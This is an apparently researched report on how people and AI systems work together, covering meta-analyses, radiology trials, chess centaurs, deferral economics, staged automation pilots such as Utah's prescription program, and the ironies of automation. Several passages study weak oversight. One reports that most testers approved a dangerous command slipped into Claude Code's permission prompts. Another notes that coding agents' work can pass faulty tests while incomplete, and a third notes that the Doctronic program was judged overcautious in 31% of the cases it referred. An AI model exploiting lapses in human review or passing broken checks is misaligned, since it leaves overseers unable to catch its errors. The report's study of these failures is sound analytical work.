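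The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost accuracy on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They did better on creative work such as writing (*g* = 0.19), but that gain came from only 34 comparisons and could have been chance. Telling people how confident the system was, or giving them an explanation, made no significant difference to synergy.

Most of these experiments used simple classifiers, which left open whether people would work better with chatbots they could question. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn against assuming that the results apply to current systems. They also describe a trial by Goh and others in which doctors reasoned through difficult diagnoses, some with GPT-4, which they could question as much as they liked. The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it and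 92% for GPT-4 alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, covering only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35 across 171 comparisons). The loss looks larger than in 2024, as one might expect if systems have improved, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks differ, so it is too early to say that synergy has become rarer.

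It is unclear whether the 2024 split recurs. The update reports that people gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were, as one would expect, but this result is for augmentation. The written results don't give separate synergy figures for experiments in which the person was better alone and those in which the AI was, so the encouraging 0.46 from 2024 remains unconfirmed for generative AI.

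Pairs did better, on both augmentation and synergy, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That makes sense, because a person who writes the argument while the AI checks the references has fewer chances to spoil the AI's work. The evidence is still weak. Vaccaro and colleagues looked at many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. Pairs that divided the work could also do better than other pairs without beating their own stronger member. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain could easily have been chance.

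The synergy figure in the update comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments that tested whether AI helped people, because the others didn't measure the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. The update counts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

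AI agents did most of the work on the update. They searched for papers, sorted through 15,495 records, read the promising ones and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. An agent built on a different company's model also checked 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts looked relevant and 83% of those about which papers to include, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies can share errors. But the results closely match those of the 2024 analysis, which people carried out by hand, so the agents' mistakes are unlikely to explain the main result.

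### Radiologists with an X-ray program

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* to find out why pairs fall short, which averages don't explain. They asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from a pool of 324 using their chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI program's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the program was not given.

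Most of the conditions had no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinions of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the program outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Its discrimination, or how well it ranked patients by risk, was 0.85, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

Radiologists had useful information to add to the program's predictions. A formula that combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the program's prediction reached 0.88. Giving radiologists the clinical history improved their estimates by about 4%, but giving them the program's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

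When radiologists saw the program's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them. This helped when the program gave a condition a probability near zero, and hurt when it gave an intermediate one. The predictions also helped radiologists who were initially uncertain, but made those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a condition out less accurate. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

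Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. To describe them, they use a model of how people revise their beliefs:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the program's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner would give both sources full weight, so *b* and *d* would both be 1. The radiologists gave the program too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. If a faint shadow worries a radiologist and the program responds to the same shadow, its agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks, because she is counting the shadow twice.

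The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, can make a radiologist's decisions worse because it can move her in the wrong direction. If she gives the program too little weight but otherwise reasons correctly, she will move in the right direction but not far enough, so the program can never make her decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid double counting, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the program, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the program's prediction. This kind of deferral is one way to combine the strengths of people and systems without asking anyone to weigh two opinions.

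A formula produced the best result in the experiment, much as Meehl would have expected. A hospital could ask radiologists for their own estimates and use a formula to combine them with the system's. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might then misreport their beliefs to influence the outcome.

Practice might also help, since the radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the program's output before they started. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. These radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the program flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patients' mortality.

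That is good for the hospital's productivity, but it doesn't show synergy, because the study has no results for the program alone. A lower rejection rate also doesn't show that the radiologists got better at judging the program. They may have rejected fewer of its correct answers, accepted more of its false alarms, or both.

### Why the most accurate system may not be the best partner

If a pair's success depends on the person knowing when to overrule the system, it might help to make the system's errors easier to predict, as Bansal and colleagues argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). They studied a person who either accepts a system's recommendation or solves the case herself, and trained the system to maximise the pair's expected performance. In simulations on real data from high-stakes fields, the most accurate system did not always produce the best pair. The best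 choice of system depended on the person's skill and how serious mistakes would be.

A phone factory could face the same choice. One program judges 920 of 1,000 phones correctly from photographs, but its errors are scattered, so the inspector can't tell when to step in and does best to accept all its verdicts. Another gets 900 right, but 80 of its 100 errors are on the 150 visibly blurred photographs. The inspector takes over those 150 and gets 120 right, while the program gets 830 of the other 850 right. Together they score 95%, compared with 92% for the first program, even though the second program is less accurate on its own.

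This gives builders a reason to accept slightly lower accuracy, but only while the inspector is better than the program on the photographs she takes over. If a new version classifies blurred photographs correctly 85% of the time, she should leave those to the program as well.

### Human partners in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players consult a chess program before each move. Later "freestyle" tournaments let teams combine people and programs however they liked. These teams became known as centaurs, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse.

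According to *The centaur programmer* (2023), teams of people and computers, known as centaurs, unexpectedly beat computers at an open chess tournament in 2005. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, writes that centaurs outperformed both the best people and the best machines in freestyle events from 2005 to 2008. Players reported that their own judgment was better than the engine's in some positions, even though the engine was stronger overall.

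As chess engines improved, the human partner's job changed. In Kasparov's account, summarised in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), people at first handled strategy while engines handled tactics. Later, people increasingly did "quality control", checking that the engine's moves fitted their plans. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) argue in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that once an engine is far stronger than its human partner, the person has few chances to improve its moves and many to make them worse. A person working with the 99% system is in the same position.

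It is much harder to say when human partners stopped helping. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the change but don't date it. The tournaments support the claim that centaurs could beat engines until about 2008, and modern engines are so strong that most players would now probably only weaken their play, but any specific year in between is mostly a guess.

Even the early evidence is weaker than it sounds. Freestyle chess teams could run several engines and compare their suggestions, so if such a team beats a single engine, the extra engines may be the reason. A fair test would pit a team against the same engines on the same computers, with a simple rule in place of the person. It would also need many games. If half of all games are draws and a human partner raises the team's expected score from 50% to 51%, researchers would need nearly 10,000 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.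 They would need about 400 if the score rose to 55%. Only seven of the 84 recent chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped tried to measure synergy.

In a simulation, Shoresh combined Maia, a program that imitates human moves, with Leela, a much stronger engine that learned by playing against itself, and found a high potential for synergy. So even a weaker player's moves may sometimes be worth choosing. But a program did the choosing, so it's unclear from this simulation whether a real player could recognise when to choose them during a game.

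The human contribution may have moved from playing the game to preparing the engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a study by Krakowski and others (2023) that compared ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Once players had strong engines, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the engines mattered more. Whether this counts as synergy depends on whether "the engine alone" includes the work of the person who configured it, since somebody has to configure even an engine that enters a tournament by itself.

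People can also learn from engines and then play without them. In another study that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, four leading grandmasters improved after studying ideas researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. This kind of augmentation may well outlast any benefit people can bring to an engine's play.

### Broken legs

In chess, the human partner has little chance of having information the engine lacks, because both have the whole board. In most other work, the person can have information that the system lacks. Meehl, who did much to show that formulas predict better than clinicians, also described when a person should overrule a good formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs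 because they are too rare to have appeared in its data, but the friend can be almost certain that the man will stay at home.

Broken-leg cases are the best reason to think that synergy may last, because a person who is worse than the system overall can still correct it when she knows a decisive fact that it lacks. The system in the earlier example is right on 990 cases in 1,000. If the person overrules it only when she knows such a fact, and this corrects three of its ten errors, the pair gets 99.3% right and makes 30% fewer errors than the system alone.

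People also see exceptions like the broken leg where there are none. If the same person overrules four of the system's right answers for reasons that seem just as good to her, the pair's accuracy falls to 98.9% and she is doing harm again. To help a system that is more accurate than she is, she has to be right in more than half of the cases in which she overrules it. Extra information doesn't guarantee this. The radiologists made better use of clinical histories than of the program's predictions, but in the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person.

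Builders can also deal with known kinds of broken leg by giving the system more information. The X-ray program could learn from clinical histories, for instance, although Agarwal and colleagues say that privacy law and practical difficulties stand in the way. A language model that reads the doctor's notes may pick up an unusual fact that nobody thought to include as an input. Such facts will keep arising, but probably fewer and fewer of them will be known only to people. People should keep their advantage longest where they learn things that nobody records, such as what a patient mentions on the way out of the room.

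This suggests asking people for facts more often than for verdicts. An inspector may know that today's phones arrived with a new protective film that creases easily. If she overrules the program one phone at a time, she will sometimes pass a real scratch. If she can instead tell the program about the film, or have it removed before the photograph, she contributes what only she knows and the program still checks for scratches.

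## How a system moves from assisting people to acting alone

A hospital can hand the reading of X-rays from radiologists to a program gradually, using what it learns at one stage to decide whether to risk the next. Ng described these stages in *Choose the Right Point On the Automation Spectrum* (February 2021), using X-ray diagnosis as his example.

### Five degrees of automation

- **Human only.** A doctor reads the X-ray without any AI.
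- **Shadow mode.** The doctor reads the X-ray and decides. The program makes its own diagnosis, which has no effect on treatment, and engineers use it later to judge how well the program does.
- **AI assistance.** The doctor is responsible for the diagnosis, but the program makes suggestions, for example by highlighting areas she should look at.
- **Partial automation.** The program diagnoses the patients it is confident about and asks a doctor to decide the rest.
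- **Full automation.** The program makes every diagnosis.

Ng would choose a level of automation based on how accurate the program is, whether people are available to help, and how quickly it must make decisions. A website with 100 milliseconds to pick an advertisement, for example, has no time to consult a person. Ng has found that both too much and too little automation can do significant harm, and he expects a team to increase automation gradually as it collects data, within ethical and legal limits. Those limits can rule out full automation no matter how accurate the program is.

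Shadow mode is the safest way to collect that data, since a bad diagnosis by the program hurts nobody. But it can't show how doctors will behave once they see the program's answers. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the predictions of a program that outperformed most radiologists did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. A program can therefore do well in shadow mode, fail to make doctors more accurate, and still be good at handling the easy cases alone. The five degrees are ordered by how much the program does, and a hospital shouldn't necessarily try them in that order.

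Some researchers have abandoned the idea of a single sequence of levels. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation about how their organisations use AI to build software. Two of the researchers had earlier published a five-level model, but the interviews persuaded them that it obscured more than it explained. They now hold that higher levels are not inherently better. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that what matters is whether an organisation's checks fit the authority it gives the AI.

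### Passing on the hard cases

Partial automation works by deferral, which takes four steps:

1. The program gives each X-ray a confidence score, such as 0.97 for "no fracture".
2. The engineers choose a threshold, say 0.95.
3. They check that the scores are calibrated, using X-rays whose answers they already know. About 97% of the diagnoses that score 0.97 should be right. If only 90% are, the engineers have to correct the scores or raise the threshold.
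4. Once in use, the program decides every X-ray that scores above the threshold and sends the others to a doctor.

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays. A program classifies 8,000 with high confidence and gets 1% of them wrong. It has low confidence on the other 2,000 and would get 15% of those wrong. Doctors would get 2% of the first group wrong and 5% of the second.

| | Errors on 8,000 confident cases | Errors on 2,000 unsure cases | Total |
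|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors read everything | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Deferral | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Full automation | 80 | 300 | 380 |
| Full automation, improved program | 80 | 80 | 160 |

With the first program, deferral achieves synergy because it beats both the doctors alone and the program alone. In the last row, a new version gets only 4% of the unsure cases wrong. Full automation would then make 20 fewer errors than deferral, because the program would be more accurate than the doctors on those cases.

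Under deferral, no doctor sees the 80 errors the program makes with confidence. *Face Datasets Under Fire, Baking With AI, Human Disabilities Baffle Algorithms*, from The Batch, the newsletter that carries Ng's letters, describes a similar problem for small businesses that advertised on Facebook. Facebook's automated systems regularly rejected advertisements for clothes designed for disabled people, sometimes because they mistook the clothes for medical devices. Sellers could appeal, but another AI system often reviewed the appeal. One company that sells trousers for wheelchair users won its appeals, which took an average of ten days each. A system that defers only when its confidence is low also needs a way for the people it affects to reach a human when it makes a confident error.

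A plain threshold also doesn't account for how good the doctor is at the case. Learned deferral is meant to fix this by estimating, for each X-ray, both the chance that the program is wrong and the chance that the doctor is. Suppose the program has a 12% chance of being wrong about a faint rib fracture, but doctors miss 20% of such fractures. A threshold of 0.95 would send the X-ray to a doctor, whereas learned deferral would leave it with the program. On an X-ray of a patient with an unusual implant, the program might have a 4% chance of error and the doctor 0.5%. Learned deferral would then send it to the doctor, even though the program's 96% chance of being right is above the threshold.

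To learn where doctors go wrong, the engineers need to compare the doctors' diagnoses with the correct ones. Shadow mode provides the doctors' diagnoses, and biopsies or later scans can provide the correct ones. Estimates of where the doctors go wrong become outdated when the staff change, because a new radiologist may be better at spotting rib fractures, for example.

### When to take the person out

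Counting errors is not quite enough to decide whether the doctors should keep reading the 2,000 unsure X-rays, because their time costs money too. For any group of cases, let *s* be the program's error rate, *h* the error rate when a person decides, *L* the cost of an error and *w* the cost of the person's time per case. Each case the person handles avoids an expected loss of (*s* − *h*) × *L* and costs *w*. The hospital should keep her on that group as long as

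(*s* − *h*) × *L* > *w*

If a reading costs $10, the doctors cost $20,000 for 2,000 X-rays. With the first program, they prevent 200 errors at a cost of $100 each, which is surely worth paying. If the program's error rate falls to 5.5%, they prevent only 10 errors at $2,000 each, and the hospital has to consider how those errors affect patients. Once the error rate falls to 4%, the doctors add errors, so paying them isn't justified at any value of *L*.

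By this rule, a person whose time costs anything should leave before the system matches her accuracy. The gap at which she should leave is *w*/*L*, the cost of her check divided by the loss from an error. If a missed tumour costs $100,000 and a reading costs $10, the doctor should stay until the program's accuracy is within 0.01 percentage points of hers. If a factory loses $5 on a scratched phone and pays 30 cents for an inspection, it can dismiss the inspector while she is still up to 6 percentage points more accurate than the system.

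The same inequality sets the threshold for deferral. Suppose each error costs $1,000, so that *w*/*L* is 1 percentage point, and doctors get 5% of the doubtful cases wrong. The program should then refer an X-ray to a doctor whenever its own chance of error is above 6%. If its confidence scores are calibrated, this means referring any X-ray that scores below 0.94.

A hospital can go wrong by applying the rule to too broad a group. Among the 2,000 unsure X-rays, 500 might come from an old machine, and the improved program might get 10% of those wrong and 2% of the other 1,500, an average of 4%. If doctors get 5% of both kinds wrong, the program does better than they do on the 2,000 as a whole but worse on the 500 from the old machine. The hospital should keep doctors on those 500, which would cut total errors from 160 to 135.

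The hospital also has to measure *h* in the job the person will be doing, since she may do better in a separate test. If the program gets worse, perhaps because the hospital has bought new scanners, the doctors should come back once (*s* − *h*) × *L* exceeds *w* again. The hospital will notice the decline only if somebody is still checking a sample of the program's diagnoses against reliable answers.

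Plans for staged automation tend to give more detail on how a system gains autonomy than on how it loses it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from agents that only recommend to agents that act within set policies. An agent should advance because it has proved reliable, and the framework includes the ability to roll it back. But the description of the stages gives no error rate that should trigger a rollback, and the paper illustrates the framework with an email agent rather than testing it. It would be better to set that error rate before any staff leave, because afterwards the organisation will have got used to the savings and the staff may have found other jobs.

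### What a clean record can prove

The errors that matter most are often too rare to show up in a trial. If a program fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles 3,000 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A program with that record could still fail about 1,000 times when reading a million X-rays. A single failure among the 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

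The number of test hours required soon becomes impractical for very safe systems. One driver-assistance software architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed aims for a failure rate of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. To support that from a clean record alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take a single car some 34,000 years of driving day and night. A large fleet of driverless taxis can collect hours much faster, but its operator changes the software long before reaching that total.

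Such changes matter because the formula assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that the same program handles them. It also assumes that somebody notices each failure, so when follow-up is poor, a clean record may only mean that failures were missed.

### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

The best evidence on removing a person comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one in which a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

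The AI program in effect replaced the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the reading work by 44%, or more than 45,000 readings, and that the screening found 29% more cancers.

Screening can find more cancers and still miss as many dangerous ones, so the researchers waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, or 82 cases against 93.

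The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers would accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the program narrowly passed. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc's headline presents the 12% reduction as established, but chance could easily have produced it. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of that size.

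Gommers and colleagues found a significant difference in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common in both groups. These percentages imply that the program's group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the other 64 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. The gain in sensitivity is good news, but its effect on health is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

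MASAI still meets the stopping rule fairly well. The hospitals saved scarce specialists a great deal of time, and the trial makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. AJMC, a managed care journal, quotes lead author Jessie Gommers as saying the results could justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical work. The trial doesn't support removing the last radiologist, since at least one read every woman's scans. It also doesn't separate the effect of losing the second reader from the effect of giving the first one a program that marks suspicious areas.

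Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. Kristina Lång, who led the study, says the bar for starting is rather low because a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. The 20% margin was a condition for accepting the new method, but neither the paper's abstract nor Lund University gives a rate of interval cancers at which a region should restore the second reader. A region using such a threshold would also be slow to detect a problem. If it screened 50,000 women, it would expect about 80 interval cancers over two years, so even a 20% rise, to 96, would take two years to appear and would be hard to distinguish from chance.

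### Eye screening without a doctor

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary clinic can take the photographs, and the program gives a result without any doctor looking at them. The maker later renamed the program LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since cleared competitors.

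The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018. The researchers decided in advance that the program had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, measured against specialist readers who had more detailed images than the program did. It gave a usable result for 96% of patients.

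The program therefore missed about one patient in eight who had the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would have happened to those patients without it, and many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, half of them would have gone to an eye doctor, and the doctor would have missed 2 of those 50. Then 52 cases go undetected without the program and 13 with it. The stopping rule gives a surprising answer here because *h* has to include patients no doctor would have seen, which is Ng's point about whether people are available.

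Doctors remain involved after the program gives its result, because patients who test positive go to an eye specialist. But the trial's pass marks only determined whether the program could start work, and set no rate of missed disease at which clinics would have to bring back human readers. The rate of missed disease would be hard to measure in ordinary use, since patients who test negative usually aren't examined again until the following year.

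### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot has a timetable for removing doctors. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic, an AI company, renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The program then either sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

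Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

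Even phase three is partial automation in Ng's terms, because the program would still pass difficult cases to doctors.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust a dose or notice a new drug interaction. The state refused, pointing out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before phase two.

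The first five months of results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, 97% of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one doctor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent check.

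The agreement's benchmarks include the rate at which doctors agree with the program but set no minimum, so it is unclear whether 91% would be good enough. The Utah Department of Commerce does set minimums for a similar pilot by Legion Health, which is limited to psychiatric medicines. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's program would fail the first of these requirements, even on the generous figure of 97%.

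The 98% pass mark may demand more consistency than doctors have, so they might fail it too. In slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the program about as often as they agreed with each other. The program has therefore reached human-level performance in the weakest sense, agreement with another person. The state could follow Ng's advice and get the doctors to agree first on what information a renewal requires.

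Agreement is also a poor guide to serious harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents and classes the disagreements as carrying minor-to-moderate risk at most. But if all 250 patients in phase one avoid serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm is still 1.2%. If all 1,250 patients in the first two phases avoid it, the bound is 0.24%. An error that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in phase one.

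The 250 patients are also spread over about 190 medicines, or little more than one patient per medicine. The list runs from folic acid to blood thinners such as apixaban, where a mistake can be far more dangerous. Under the stopping rule, the state would decide medicine by medicine, or at least class by class, and ask for much more evidence about blood thinners than about vitamins.

Phase three would catch rare errors slowly. If the program handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error a month, doctors who review a random 10% will take about ten months to find one, by which time the errors will have harmed ten patients. Complaints from patients and pharmacists should reveal some errors sooner. Doctors could also review a larger share of renewals for riskier medicines.

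The program itself may change in the meantime. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. This would lower the threshold for approval, and the system has no record of deciding the newly approved cases alone. The state, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the same article, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of scope creep, in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool without facing the original level of scrutiny.

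Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement runs for only 12 months, so at this pace it could expire before the program has renewed many prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case.

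The state can put doctors back by modifying or canceling the pilot if the program misses its safety benchmarks, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but officials aren't required to act. The state's letter to the board doesn't include a rate of harm or disagreement that would return the program from phase three to phase one. However, officials had dropped two medicines from the list by November, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), so patients who need those have to ask a doctor again.

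Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises three more clinical pilots that Utah announced in October 2026. Nolla Health's program goes further than Doctronic's because it writes new prescriptions, though only for eight topical acne treatments. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the program sends them out, and for the next 400 patients they review them weekly, after they are sent. From then on, they check at least 10% each month. If doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That would be alarming for a blood thinner, but the most likely side effects of these creams are redness and peeling, so an error would do little enough harm to make the shorter trial defensible.

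The other two companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. August AI's program will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, much as Doctronic's does, and Expect Fitness's will plan pelvic floor therapy. A doctor or therapist stays involved until regulators decide that the evidence is good enough, even if the program has already reached a set number of patients.

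## Why people supervise reliable systems badly

Staged plans such as Utah's leave people to catch a system's errors once it does most of the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why people tend to be bad at this job and why it gets harder as the system improves. She wrote about operators in automated industrial plants, but researchers now apply her argument to cars and AI agents.

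### The ironies of automation

Engineers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of a process as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over if it fails.

An operator who takes over must handle the controls well and understand how the plant behaves, and people keep both abilities only by using them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge warns that an expert who has only been watching may now perform like a novice. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Emergencies also require more skill than normal operation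 because they are unusual.

The plant's owners installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator can, so she can't verify its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller can also compensate for a growing fault, which hides the fault until it is too late to correct.

These problems get worse as the system improves. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 phones a day behind a sorting program. If the program misjudges 1 phone in 100, she sees ten errors a day and stays in practice. If it misjudges 1 in 10,000, she sees one error about every two working weeks. At 30 cents a check, each error she catches then costs the factory at least $3,000, compared with $30 at the higher error rate. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on operator training.

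### Lapses of attention

Bainbridge, citing experiments Mackworth published in 1950, says that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

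Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on attention. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs many commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

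Unlike somebody watching a quiet display, these testers had plenty to do, but hardly any of the requests mattered. They were also working in a test environment, and would probably have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment at random. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 requests may already have been hastier people.

### Automation bias

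A fair measure of automation bias needs cases in which the system is wrong. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove bias, since accepting a good system's answer is usually right. In the study of knee scans discussed earlier, when the AI wrongly disagreed with a doctor's correct first diagnosis, the doctor abandoned that diagnosis only 9% of the time.

The doctors in that study had committed to their own answers before they saw the AI's, which probably reduced its influence on them. People agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring.

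*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes shortcuts that even experienced developers take when they oversee coding agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail on the errors that a reviewer is there to catch. For instance, some of the faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro let incomplete solutions pass.

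### Loss of skill

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI program that points out possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

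The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in one country. A seasonal effect, or a change in which patients had colonoscopies without the program, could account for some of the fall. The interval matches one calculated as if all 1,443 procedures were independent. Since the same 19 doctors performed them, a few bad months for three or four could have moved the result, and the true uncertainty may be larger.

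Even if the program did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less hard when the program was off, because they were used to it highlighting growths. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised this possibility, while noting that AI still spots more cancers overall. The difference matters for a hospital because doctors can look harder as soon as they know about the problem, but they need practice to regain lost skill.

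Bainbridge worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which their successors would never acquire. The Polish study can't test this because all 19 doctors were experienced before it began. A trainee who has always worked with the program may have a lower rate without it than any of these doctors.

### More output than people can review

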